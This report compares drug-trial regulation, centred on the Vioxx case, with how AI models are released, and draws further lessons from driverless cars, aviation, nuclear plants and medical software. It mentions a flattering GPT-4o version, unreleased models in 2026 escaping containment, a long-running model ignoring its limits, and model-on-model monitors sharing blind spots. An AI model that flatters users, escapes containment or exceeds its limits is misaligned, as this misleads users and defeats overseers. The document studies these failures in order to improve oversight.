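An ethics board (in the United States, an institutional review board) must approve the plan for a trial before the first volunteer takes the drug. An American board must include at least one non-scientist and at least one person with no other tie to the institution. It can suspend a trial already running.

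In many trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug and who is getting a placebo. This keeps their hopes from influencing the results, but it also keeps them from noticing if the people on the drug are doing worse. Large trials therefore often have a data safety monitoring board, a small committee of outside doctors and statisticians who periodically review each group's results. The board can recommend stopping the trial early if the drug is doing harm, or if it works so well that withholding it from the other patients would be wrong.

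The company and the FDA also agree in advance on the trial's endpoints, the outcomes that will decide whether the drug has succeeded. This prevents the company from measuring many outcomes and advertising only those that look good. If a company measured 20 unrelated outcomes of a useless drug, and each had a 5 per cent chance of looking good by luck, the chance of at least one apparent success would be 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 per cent.

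Some endpoints, called surrogate endpoints, are substitutes for the outcome people care about. A cancer trial may measure tumour size because measuring survival would take years longer. Surrogate endpoints can mislead, however. OpenAI treated users' approval as a surrogate for a good answer in April 2025, when users in its trial preferred the version of GPT-4o that flattered them.

### Vioxx

Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck, passed through this whole system and still did great harm. Older drugs of its type can cause stomach ulcers and bleeding. Vioxx seemed less likely to, so the FDA gave it a fast six-month review and approved it in May 1999. In *Statement of Sandra Kweder, M.D.* (Kweder, 2004), the deputy director of the FDA's Office of New Drugs defended the agency's record to the Senate. She said that about 5,000 patients had taken Vioxx in trials before approval and had shown no increased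 risk of heart attack or stroke.

Merck then compared Vioxx with naproxen, an older painkiller, in about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Heart attacks were five times as common in the Vioxx group. The trial had no placebo group, because leaving people with severe arthritis in pain for so long would have been intolerable. The result could therefore mean either that Vioxx caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them. Merck favoured the second explanation and kept selling Vioxx. In April 2002 the FDA added the finding to the label.

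A trial of whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the bowel settled the question. Merck gave 2,586 people either the drug or a placebo. After three years, according to NEJM Clinician, 3.6 per cent of the Vioxx group had suffered a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 2.0 per cent of the placebo group. *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* gives the numbers as 46 and 26 people. The difference appeared only after about 18 months. The trial's safety board decided to halt it, and Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide in September 2004.

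By then more than 80 million people had taken Vioxx (rofecoxib), according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026). If all of them had faced the extra risk seen in the bowel trial, 16 heart attacks and strokes per 1,000 people, the drug would have caused about 1.3 million. The real number was probably lower, since many people took it only briefly. In *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, Graham (2004) estimated between 88,000 and 139,000 extra cases of heart attack or sudden cardiac death in the United States alone.

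The early trials missed this harm because it took a long time to appear and looked like something that happens to older people anyway. The 3/n ceiling on rare failures does not explain the miss, since an extra 16 cases per 1,000 is not rare. A doctor whose 74-year-old patient has a heart attack has little reason to blame a painkiller. Moslemzadeh and colleagues note that doctors and patients fail to report more than 90 per cent of serious drug reactions, and that voluntary reports are especially poor at revealing a rise in a common illness. If a chatbot made lonely people slightly lonelier over a year, the harm would be hard to detect for the same reasons.

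Moslemzadeh and colleagues looked for a quicker way to detect harm. They took British patients who had used Vioxx and later had a heart attack, a stroke or heart failure, and compared each patient's use of the drug in the three months before the event with their use in earlier periods. The first two years of records would have been enough to link Vioxx to the illness. The estimate was imprecise, ranging from about two to eight times the usual risk, and the researchers knew in advance which harm to look for. Even so, the records could have provided a serious warning about three years before Merck withdrew the drug.

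Graham, a safety scientist at the FDA, thought the agency had missed warnings of its own. He told the Senate that a Merck trial before approval had found a nearly sevenfold rise in heart attacks. That is hard to reconcile with Kweder's account, though a ratio like that can come from a handful of cases. Graham also described a conflict of interest, because the office that had approved Vioxx decided what to do about it afterwards. He accused such offices of reacting to bad news with denial because they regarded the drugs as their own. He also said managers had pressed him to soften his findings. Kweder replied that colleagues had raised scientific questions and that Graham had changed his conclusions voluntarily.

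### An AI release, stage by stage

The table compares these stages with a release at a large AI developer such as OpenAI.

| Drug | Nearest counterpart for an AI model | Safeguard that is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | Pre-release evaluation, red-teaming, replay of old conversations | A duty to show the results to a regulator before anyone uses the product |
| Permission to test on people | Review by the company's own safety committee | An outside body that can refuse, and informed consent |
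| Phase 1 | Use by staff and outside testers | Close checks on each person's health |
| Phase 2 | Limited release to selected customers, or a small A/B test | Participants who have the problem that the product is supposed to help with |
| Phase 3 | None: general release takes its place | A comparison group, endpoints fixed in advance and a safety board |
| Approval | The decision of the company's leaders to launch | A public authority that can say no |
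| Post-market surveillance | Automatic monitoring, user complaints and rollback | A duty to report harm to outsiders |

Drug companies and AI developers both begin with a few people and add more. A drug company adds people so that a comparison can detect smaller differences, whereas an AI developer mostly waits to see whether anything goes wrong. Waiting works well for failures that users recognise at once, but it would not have exposed the danger of Vioxx, and it is a poor way to find out whether a chatbot changes how people feel about their families.

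An AI developer's safety committee is also less independent than a trial's safety board. OpenAI's leaders cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, but they had to weigh the test results against the company's revenue and its race with rivals. The members of a safety board have no product to launch, and they see the harm in each group before anyone else in the trial does.

The largest difference may be that a drug stays the same throughout a trial, even one lasting three years, while an AI system can change as people use it. A person who talked to ChatGPT every day in April 2025 used at least two versions of GPT-4o in a single week, without choosing the changes. If that person had become ill in May, researchers would have struggled to tell which version was responsible.

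In some respects AI developers are better placed than drug companies. They can roll back a hosted model within days, whereas patients may still have tablets at home after a drug is withdrawn. They can read the chatbot's conversations with a user who came to harm, while Merck could not watch its drug at work inside a patient. AI developers can also recruit far more people, so cost and the number of participants are not the main obstacles to a proper trial of a chatbot.

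### Where the comparison breaks down

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examine whether drug rules would suit frontier AI models. They define approval regulation as a regulator's interdependent powers to make a company run tests and to block its product based on the results. They conclude that the rules for drugs rest on conditions that AI does not yet meet.

A regulator has to know what it is approving. It can identify a drug by its molecule, but developers and their customers frequently change AI models. They train a model further on new data, or connect it to software that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks, and either change can make it more dangerous. If every change needed approval, a company might wait months to repair a fault. If small changes were exempt, the company would have an incentive to classify most changes as small. The OpenAI update that made its model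 flatter users would probably have been exempt, since it was a routine revision of a model already on sale.

The regulator also has to know what might go wrong. Many drugs strain the liver, so researchers know to look for liver damage, how to measure it and roughly how often to expect it. With AI, people may be able to list dangers without being able to estimate how likely they are, and there may be other dangers that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the tests that regulators ran on financial institutions before the 2008 crisis, which covered various bad years but none with a severe enough fall in house prices.

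This objection is much stronger for catastrophes than for everyday harms. Nobody can run a trial to find out how often a model helps start a pandemic. But emotional dependence, delusions and suicidal crises were recognized as risks years ago, and psychologists already have ways to measure them. Researchers could also observe the more common ones in a few thousand people.

The harm from a drug falls mostly on the people who take it, whereas AI can also harm people who don't use it. A model could help one user attack thousands of strangers. A trial that assigns individual users at random to a chatbot would miss much of the harm to others. Researchers could instead assign whole schools or towns, as they sometimes do for vaccines, and look for effects on everyone in them. That would detect a change in loneliness or cheating at school, but it would not work for a computer virus that spreads worldwide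 from one laptop.

A failed drug is usually harmless in storage, but an unreleased AI model can still be dangerous. Carpenter and Ezell warn that someone could steal one, and in the incidents of 2026, unreleased models got out of the systems meant to contain them. METR's objection that checks at the public launch come too late applies to both dangers.

Finally, a regulator can see that drug trials are happening, because they take place in hospitals and involve many outside professionals. An AI laboratory can test a model privately and not disclose an unwelcome result. Banks also have secrets, but Carpenter and Ezell count more than 60,000 bank examiners in American government agencies, and nothing comparable exists for AI. They see some hope in the fact that frontier models need enormous computing power, which a regulator could detect from outside.

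Carpenter and Ezell do not think these problems rule out an FDA for AI. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and they suggest that governments start with lighter rules, such as compulsory reports, and learn from the results. They admit that the worst risks could arrive before governments have learned enough. A government that followed their advice would in effect be deploying its own rules iteratively, and would face the same objection as OpenAI.

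### What could carry over

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), a report based partly on a workshop with experts on drugs and AI, takes no position on whether AI needs its own agency. It looks for parts of the drug system that would be useful on their own. One is the burden of proof, since a drug company has to show that its product is safe before the product is approved. For most AI systems in the United States, journalists, researchers and injured users have to find the harm first, although they have the least money and access to the evidence.

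The burden of proof matters partly because it shifts sharply when a drug goes on sale. Graham complained that the FDA required 95 per cent certainty that a drug worked before approving it, but then 95 per cent certainty that it did harm before acting against it. Studies large enough to prove harm to that standard were often impossible. He compared the second requirement to refusing to carry an umbrella unless the chance of rain is at least 95 per cent. His account simplifies how statistical tests work, but the burden does shift at approval, and an AI company that launches before meeting any such burden is in the easier position from the first day.

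The AI Now Institute also wants developers to prove that their products do some good. The FDA weighs a drug's risks against its benefits, so it needs evidence of both. Even a small risk may be too much for a product with no proven benefit. In red-teaming, testers look for faults, and the company chooses the tests. Nobody asks the company to show that an AI tutor teaches anything, or that a chatbot's comfort lasts after the conversation ends.

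The regulator's access to company information is another part of the drug system that could be applied to AI. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, the FDA can demand trial results and patient data, inspect a company's premises and, in some cases, read its internal emails. The FDA publishes only a summary, so companies keep most of their trade secrets. A regulator with the same powers over OpenAI in April 2025 could have seen both the enthusiastic ratings and the staff discussion about sycophancy. The AI Now Institute says people knew little about how most drugs worked until companies had to find out to sell them, and it expects a similar effect for AI.

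Carpenter and Ezell point out that the need for repeated approvals gives a drug company a reason not to mislead the FDA. The company makes most of its profit from its newest products, so it will soon need the agency's approval again. This incentive might work even better on AI developers, because they replace their models far more often than drug companies replace their drugs. Fines are a weaker incentive because large technology companies treat them as an ordinary cost of doing business, according to the AI Now Institute.

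The two institutes disagree about what should need approval. The AI Now Institute thinks that drug-style review works best for a particular application, such as software that screens job applicants, because nobody can check a general-purpose model against every use it might have. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants a compulsory check on the underlying model, with a second check for its riskiest applications. It argues that by the time a fault shows up in one application, thousands of other products built on the same model may have it too.

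Reviewing a model and reviewing its applications suit different kinds of risk. Help with making a biological weapon comes from the model itself, so a regulator that waited for applications built on the model would miss it. A chatbot's effect on lonely people depends on its tone, its memory and who uses it, so testing the model alone will not reveal it. ChatGPT is hard to fit into either approach because it is a finished product that people use for almost anything. Almost every use of it resembles off-label prescribing, in which doctors prescribe a drug for conditions other than those the FDA approved it for.

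Neither institute thinks the FDA is a perfect model. Companies' fees fund about half of its budget, and the Ada Lovelace Institute reports that about a quarter of the members of its advisory committees had conflicts of interest over a recent five-year period. Trials can cost tens of millions of dollars, which only large companies can afford. An equally expensive process for AI could protect OpenAI and Google from smaller competitors.

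### The cost of waiting

A drug takes 10.5 years on average to get from the start of Phase 1 to approval, according to BIO, the biotechnology industry's association. If GPT-3 had started Phase 1 when OpenAI opened it to selected customers in June 2020, and had moved at that pace, it would reach the public in December 2030. Many people would have gone without help with work, study or learning a language, and nobody would have counted them. A regulator that approves a bad drug has to answer for harm to identifiable people, whereas people harmed by the delay of a good drug usually do not know that a treatment existed.

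The delay also prevents harm. Thalidomide is the classic example, since the FDA's refusal to approve it spared most American families. Graham estimates that 5,000 to 10,000 children elsewhere had birth defects, while the Ada Lovelace Institute puts the number at 20,000. Carpenter and Ezell report that European countries long had looser drug rules than the United States but then tightened them, even though looser rules might have attracted the industry. This suggests that disasters like thalidomide changed people's minds about whether caution was worth its drawbacks.

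Norstella's success rates help us judge whether the trials are worthwhile on average, which one famous disaster cannot show. Of the drugs that pass Phase 1, only 14 per cent (0.28 × 0.55 × 0.92) reach the market. If companies could sell every drug that had passed Phase 1, about six in every seven would be drugs that they now abandon or fail to get approved. If they had to wait until a drug passed Phase 2, the share would be about half. Patients would get the good drugs years earlier, but neither they nor their doctors could tell which ones were good.

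The FDA approves 92 per cent of the drugs that companies submit, so its final review mostly delays drugs that it goes on to accept. But companies decide what to submit knowing that the agency will check it, and they would probably submit weaker evidence if it stopped. Critics can still fairly ask whether the review needs to take so long. During the COVID-19 pandemic, regulators and companies made the process much faster by overlapping steps that normally follow one another, and vaccines reached the public within about a year, after large trials with placebo groups.

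One compromise is to approve a product early on condition that the company studies it afterwards. This is close to what AI developers propose, and the record in medicine is discouraging. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, for which manufacturers had made 85 commitments to do further research. Five years later they had fulfilled 26, or 31 per cent, and had submitted another 8 studies for review. Some of the others may have been delayed for good reasons, but a company that can already sell its drug gains little from an expensive study that could lead the FDA to withdraw approval.

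The harm done by delay varies greatly between AI products. Holding back a model that finds tumours on scans for a year could lead to deaths, whereas users who wait a year for a chatbot with a warmer personality lose much less, because they can go on using the old one. Most updates are more like the new personality than the tumour finder. The length of a trial is a more serious problem, because a developer may replace a model several times before a harm like that of Vioxx appears.

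### A trial of emotional support

A trial of a single narrow use would avoid many of the difficulties that Carpenter and Ezell describe. One example is a chatbot offered as emotional support for lonely adults. The product is one fixed version of the model with its standing instructions, memory and filters. The developer runs it on its own machines, so it can keep that version available to participants throughout the trial, even if it releases other versions to everyone else.

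The researchers could begin with 50 to 100 volunteers for a month, with clinicians reading the conversations and ready to step in. A second stage might follow 300 people for three months and compare different limits on daily use, as an early drug trial compares doses. Both stages should leave out people with psychosis or a recent suicide attempt. But such people will use the finished product, so the researchers would have to study them separately, under medical care, before anyone could call it safe for the general public. Teenagers would also need their own trial, with their parents' permission.

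The main trial would assign lonely adults at random to the chatbot or to a list of ordinary sources of help, such as local groups and telephone lines. Comparing the chatbot only with another chatbot would repeat the problem with naproxen, because a difference could mean that one was harmful or that the other was helpful. The main endpoint would be the score on a standard loneliness questionnaire after one year. The researchers would also record:

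- depression, suicidal thoughts and visits to hospital
- signs of delusion or mania
- hours spent with other people
- distress when the chatbot is unavailable

The researchers would not count satisfaction or daily use as a benefit, since people liked the flattering GPT-4o. Interviewers who do not know which group a participant is in should do the assessments. Each participant could also name a friend or relative for the researchers to contact, because someone who is losing touch with reality may be the last to notice, and people close to a user can also be harmed.

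To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a small improvement in loneliness, a fifth of a standard deviation, the trial needs about 390 people in each group. Testing for safety requires far more people. Suppose that 1 per cent of such people would normally go to hospital in a mental health crisis within a year. Detecting a doubling to 2 per cent would take about 2,300 people in each group, by the sample-size formula used earlier for chatbot updates, or about 3,100 if a quarter drop out. The trial would then need more than 6,000 people in total, twice as many as the largest Phase 3 trials in the FDA's guide. It would still miss a rise from 1 to 1.2 per cent, which a developer would have to look for among its millions of users after approval.

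People in the comparison group could start using a different chatbot at any time. The researchers cannot forbid this for a year, but they can recruit people who do not already use a chatbot for company and ask them regularly whether they have started. If a fifth of the comparison group turned to a similar chatbot, the measured difference would shrink by about a fifth, and the researchers would need over 50% more participants to detect it as reliably.

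A safety board would review the results every three months under written stopping rules. These would require stronger evidence to stop the trial at the early reviews, when chance differences are common. The trial should run for two years, since the harm from Vioxx appeared only after about 18 months. If loneliness had clearly fallen after one year and crises had not risen, a regulator could allow a wider release while the second year continued. The developer could then test each later version against the approved one in a shorter trial. Researchers should follow participants for a few months after they lose access, because some may have come to rely on the chatbot and could be harmed by losing it.

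## Comparison with self-driving cars, aircraft and medical software

Drug trials are a poor fit for AI models that change every few weeks and can hurt people who never use them. Regulators of some other products already face similar difficulties. Self-driving cars learn on streets full of people who gave no consent, aircraft must avoid failures too rare to show up in any trial, and companies keep revising medical software after its approval.

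### California's permits for driverless cars

A company needs a permit from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to run self-driving cars on public roads. It must test them first with a trained driver at the wheel and then with nobody in the driver's seat before it can apply to offer a commercial service. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), ordinary cars must cover at least 50,000 miles in each test phase. The company must also submit a safety case for the hardware, the software and how it runs the service. Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, explains that the DMV assesses the safety case itself, sometimes with outside experts. Before granting a commercial permit, the DMV must give public notice and find that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk", a term the rules do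 not define.

A second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), regulates passenger rides. CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs* describes pilot schemes with free rides, followed by services that may charge fares. In June 2022 the commission issued its first permit for paid driverless rides to the company Cruise. The permit allowed up to 30 cars on selected San Francisco streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at no more than 30 miles an hour, but not in heavy rain or fog.

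Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, each company must name the roads and conditions its cars are designed for and certify that the cars cannot drive themselves outside those limits. To change the limits, it generally has to update its safety case and test for another 25,000 miles. AI developers sometimes limit who can use a model, but they seldom confine it to a few subjects. For example, someone who signs up to ChatGPT for help with a spreadsheet can also ask it about chest pains.

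Meeting the mileage requirement is fairly weak evidence of safety. By the 3/n rule, a fleet that drove 50,000 miles without an injury crash could still have a rate as high as 60 per million miles, about 16 times the human rate that the robotaxi company Waymo uses for comparison. Lowering that upper limit to the human rate would take about 800,000 miles without an injury crash. The DMV therefore has to rely heavily on the safety case and on what happens after a service opens.

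Pedestrians have no say in whether they take part in road tests of self-driving cars. In *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology*, Mollen (2024) argues that people exposed to privately run tests deserve the same protection as subjects of academic research, because nothing about the research itself justifies treating them differently. He also warns that when universities and companies work together, they can use the difference between their obligations to evade the ethics rules.

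A defender of road testing can reply that learner drivers also practise among strangers, and that the public accepts this because learners need a permit and a supervisor. California treats driverless cars much the same way, using a public authority's permission in place of each person's consent, as van de Poel recommends. But a fault in Waymo's software can affect the whole fleet, not just one car as a learner's bad habit does.

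### Waymo's crash record

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo publishes their crash rates, which include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

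Waymo's researchers calculated the human crash rates by dividing the number of passenger-vehicle crashes in police records by the miles people drove in the counties where Waymo operates, leaving out freeways. They then gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, since busy parts of a city have more crashes. They also raised the human injury figure to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that people are thought not to report to the police.

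That last adjustment favours Waymo, but without it the human injury rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74 per cent lower.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, reached a similar conclusion from a smaller sample. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers excluded incidents too minor for an ordinary driver to report, which left 64 crashes. Waymo had 68 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. In San Francisco it had only 35 per cent fewer crashes overall, and in Austin, where the sample was small, it had 4 per cent more.

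This is much better evidence than any AI developer has published about a chatbot's effects on its users. It exists partly because police have counted crashes by human drivers for decades, whereas nobody keeps a comparable count of how often friends, doctors or search engines give dangerous advice. Even for cars, IIHS researchers could not calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors, because only Waymo disclosed its driverless mileage, and it did so voluntarily.

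Waymo's figures combine many versions of its software. In an interview for *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, warned that today's system may differ from the one that drove many of those miles. Waymo answers that recent miles make up most of the total, and that dividing the miles by version would leave too little data for firm conclusions. It does not report deaths separately, because even 271 million miles are too few to draw firm conclusions about them. The figures also cannot show how safe the cars are on freeways, where California intervened.

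### The freeway bar

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo from operating driverless cars on the state's freeways. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in every other market but continued to carry passengers on city streets.

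Waymo had tried to fix the problem before California banned it from freeways. Potter writes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company halted freeway rides in May, reported more than a dozen incursions into closed work zones to the federal government in June, and gradually resumed the rides from late July. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), a DMV spokesperson attributed the ban to "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working. Waymo had learned from live use, changed its system and released it again, but the incursions continued, and the state had let it resume without adequate proof that the change would work.

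Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said that nobody was hurt. The suspension of freeway rides may have done some harm if riders switched to human drivers, who crash more often. But Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, so the company could not show that its cars were safer there, and the same fault had exposed construction workers to danger twice in a year. The DMV acted within a week, before anyone was injured, and shut down only the part of the service that had failed. Freeway rides can resume when Waymo shows that its cars handle work zones and emergency vehicles reliably. Developers of AI models, by contrast, have mostly decided for themselves what to withdraw and when a repair is good enough.

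California's regulators also depend on what companies tell them. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after a human driver had knocked her into its path. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of initially failing to disclose the dragging, which Cruise disputed. The new rules require regular reports of system failures, stranded vehicles, hard braking, collisions and miles driven, so companies have less choice about what to disclose.

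### How an aircraft gets its certificate

An airliner may not carry paying passengers until a public authority has approved its design. In the United States, the manufacturer and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first agree which safety rules apply and how the company will show that it meets each one, whether by calculation, laboratory test or flight test. If the FAA is satisfied with the evidence, it issues a type certificate for the design. The factory and each aircraft it builds need separate approvals.

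Engineers usually aim for no more than one failure that could destroy an aircraft per billion flight hours. Test flights could not demonstrate this rate, because even a test with no failures would need three billion hours, or about 1,000 years for 1,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year. Engineers instead work out how parts can fail and add backups. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. The rules also forbid designs in which any single failure could cause a catastrophe.

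Software does not wear out, so it has no failure rate that engineers can multiply as they do for physical parts. The FAA instead accepts a strict development method. For the most critical programs, the company must trace every requirement to the code that fulfils it and the tests that check it. Nobody can do this for a language model, because no engineer wrote its billions of parameters to meet particular requirements. But developers could apply the method to the ordinary software around a model, such as the program that limits its permissions or shuts it down.

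Aviation also has a way to learn from mistakes that do no damage. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake there six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting scheme for pilots, air traffic controllers and others. It removes names from the reports and shares the lessons throughout the industry. The FAA generally does not punish people for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days. NASA has no power to punish anyone, which makes it easier to trust. The scheme has received more than two million reports, but they cannot be used to measure how often a mistake happens because reporting is voluntary.

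AI companies have published some of their near misses, such as OpenAI's account of the long-running model that ignored its limits. But they choose which ones to publish and when, and their staff have no neutral body to report to, as aviation workers do in NASA. Aviation also has an independent accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board. It does not certify aircraft, so it avoids the conflict of interest that Graham saw at the drug regulator.

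### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to approve work on its behalf. Boeing's employees gave many of these approvals for the 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in 2017 as a new version of a design from the 1960s.

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing added a program called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. During development, the company extended it to lower speeds and let it move the horizontal stabilizer on the tail about four times as far each time it activated. MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. FAA officials agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual without fully understanding how powerful it had become.

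Boeing had also assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation and respond within about four seconds. A congressional investigation later found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012. In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. In December an FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the 737 MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in much the same way, killing another 157 people.

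Delegation can work. Airliners became extremely safe under this system, and a manufacturer's engineers often know its design best. But Boeing's representatives were checking the work of their own employer, which wanted to finish quickly and spare airlines the cost of extra pilot training. The FAA also assessed changes separately and lost track of their combined effect. OpenAI made a similar mistake with the flattering version of GPT-4o, whose changes had each looked good when tested separately. After the deadly Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA left the aircraft in service while they worked out how to apply what they had learned.

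### Layers of protection in nuclear plants

Robinson wanted AI companies to copy nuclear plants as well as airports. The most useful nuclear idea is probably defence in depth, which means placing several barriers between a fault and the public so that no single mistake can cause a disaster. Suppose a plant has three barriers and each fails in one emergency in 100. If they fail independently, all three will fail together in one emergency in a million. But if one emergency in 10,000 disables all three at once, the risk is about a hundred times higher.

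Safeguards that share a weakness can fail together, as they did at Fukushima in 2011, when a tsunami cut off the plant's cooling by flooding most of its backup generators and much of its electrical equipment. AI developers face the same problem if they use one language model to monitor another, because models with similar training may share a blind spot. Three such monitors may offer little more protection than one. A physical limit on what the model can reach, such as a disconnected network, is more likely to fail for different reasons than the monitors do.

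### Medical software that changes after approval

The Food and Drug Administration regulates software as a medical device if it diagnoses or treats patients. Most devices that use AI reach the American market after the company shows that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. Newer kinds of device need more evidence, and the riskiest usually need clinical trials. If a company later makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it normally has to apply again.

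The Therac-25, a radiation machine for treating cancer, shows that a product can resemble its predecessor and still be much more dangerous. Earlier models had physical safeguards that blocked an excessive dose, but the manufacturer left some of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. Between 1985 and 1987 the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three died of their injuries.

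Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, two computer scientists who investigated the accidents, describe how the manufacturer failed to reproduce an early overdose, suspected a faulty switch and replaced it. The company then claimed that the machine was at least 100,000 times safer. More overdoses followed. A hospital physicist in Texas and the machine's operator eventually reproduced one by correcting an entry on the screen very quickly. The manufacturer's tests had not covered such fast corrections, which experienced operators made every day.

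To spare companies a new application for every change, Congress in 2022 let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The plan has three parts:

- a description of the changes the company intends to make
- the data, methods and tests it will use for each change, with the results it must achieve
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, including their combined effect

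For example, the plan for a program that looks for strokes on brain scans might let the company retrain it on images from a new make of scanner, as long as it still finds 95 per cent of strokes in a fixed set of test scans. If the new version passes, the company can release it without another application; otherwise it must keep the old version. Teaching the program to find tumours would need a fresh review, because that would change its purpose.

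Such a plan could cover an AI model updated every few weeks if the updates were narrow enough. A developer might get advance permission to refresh a chatbot's knowledge, make it faster or strengthen its refusals, subject to tests for sycophancy, dangerous advice and emotional dependence. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o would probably have needed a separate review, because it added users' approval as a training signal. But if OpenAI had listed that change in its plan and forgotten to include a test for sycophancy, the plan would have allowed the update.

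Each update would also have to match the approved version, not just the one before it. Suppose a plan allowed each update to raise the rate of bad answers by 2 per cent, and the developer released an update every two weeks. After a year the rate could be 67 per cent higher, even though every update had passed.

This kind of plan suits a new generation of models poorly. The FDA can judge the stroke program's plan because it knows what the program is for and what a correct answer looks like. A developer cannot describe in advance all the abilities a larger model will have, or promise that old tests will cover them. Routine updates could go through an agreed plan, while a new base model, access to new tools or a new group of users would require a full review.

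### European rules for tests on people

The European Union's AI Act applies something like medical research ethics to certain tests of AI. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they are used for purposes such as choosing job applicants, grading students or deciding who gets credit. A developer that wants to test a high-risk system on real people before selling it must submit a plan to a national authority. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the test can usually go ahead. The test may run for up to six months, and the developer can extend it by another six if it explains why.

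Participants must give informed consent after learning the test's purpose, its duration and their rights. They can leave at any time without giving a reason and ask the developer to delete their personal data. Staff must be able to reverse or ignore the system's decisions, and the developer must report serious incidents. Police tests don't need consent if asking for it would defeat the test, but they must not harm the people involved.

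These testing rules apply from 2 August 2026. In 2026, EU institutions agreed to postpone most other duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

The consent rules cover a company that tries hiring software on 200 applicants before selling it, but not one that releases a new general-purpose chatbot to hundreds of millions of people. The chatbot's wide range of uses does not by itself make it high-risk, and its maker is putting a product on the market rather than running a test. The Act places separate duties on makers of general-purpose models, but none requires them to ask users for consent. A developer therefore faces stricter consent rules for a small, supervised trial than for a general release, even if it learns from both.

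### What general-purpose models could borrow

Regular reports would probably be the easiest feature to adopt. An AI developer could tell a regulator how many serious failures it found and out of how many conversations, as California now collects reports of crashes and miles driven. Without the second number, a company with more users could look more dangerous than a smaller competitor with a worse model. The developer would also have to report how it searched, because a company that doesn't look for delusions won't have any to report. A confidential scheme like NASA's could collect reports of near misses from staff and share the lessons with rival companies.

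Limits on where a product may operate suit AI agents better than chatbots. A developer can hardly stop people from mentioning their health to a chatbot, but it can restrict which websites, files and payment systems an agent can reach. An agent might begin with read-only access, then make changes that a person approves, and act alone only after it has done enough supervised work with few failures. If it made serious mistakes on government websites, a regulator could bar it from those and let it continue elsewhere, as the DMV did with Waymo on freeways.

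Companies would still do most of the testing, because they have the models and the specialists. The 737 MAX case suggests that a regulator should at least choose some of the tests, receive the raw results and be told about every important change to a system after its first review. Employees who check a model on the regulator's behalf would need protection from managers who want to launch it. A separate body should investigate serious failures, so that nobody has to judge their own earlier approval.

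Language models cannot yet meet aviation's target of one failure in a billion hours, because nobody can calculate how they fail. Developers can keep a model out of settings where a failure would be catastrophic only if they control the machines it runs on. A regulator could suspend a hosted model or narrow its permissions within hours. For published weights, the regulator would need evidence of safety before publication, as the FAA does before an aircraft carries passengers.

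## Government review before release

Congress has not passed a law requiring developers to get permission before releasing a language model, and no American agency has the power over these models that the FAA has over airliners. But in June 2026 the federal government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two strongest models, and two weeks later it limited OpenAI's newest model to about 20 customers. Both actions came within a month of an order in which President Trump disclaimed any licensing requirement.

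### From "an FDA drug" to a voluntary framework

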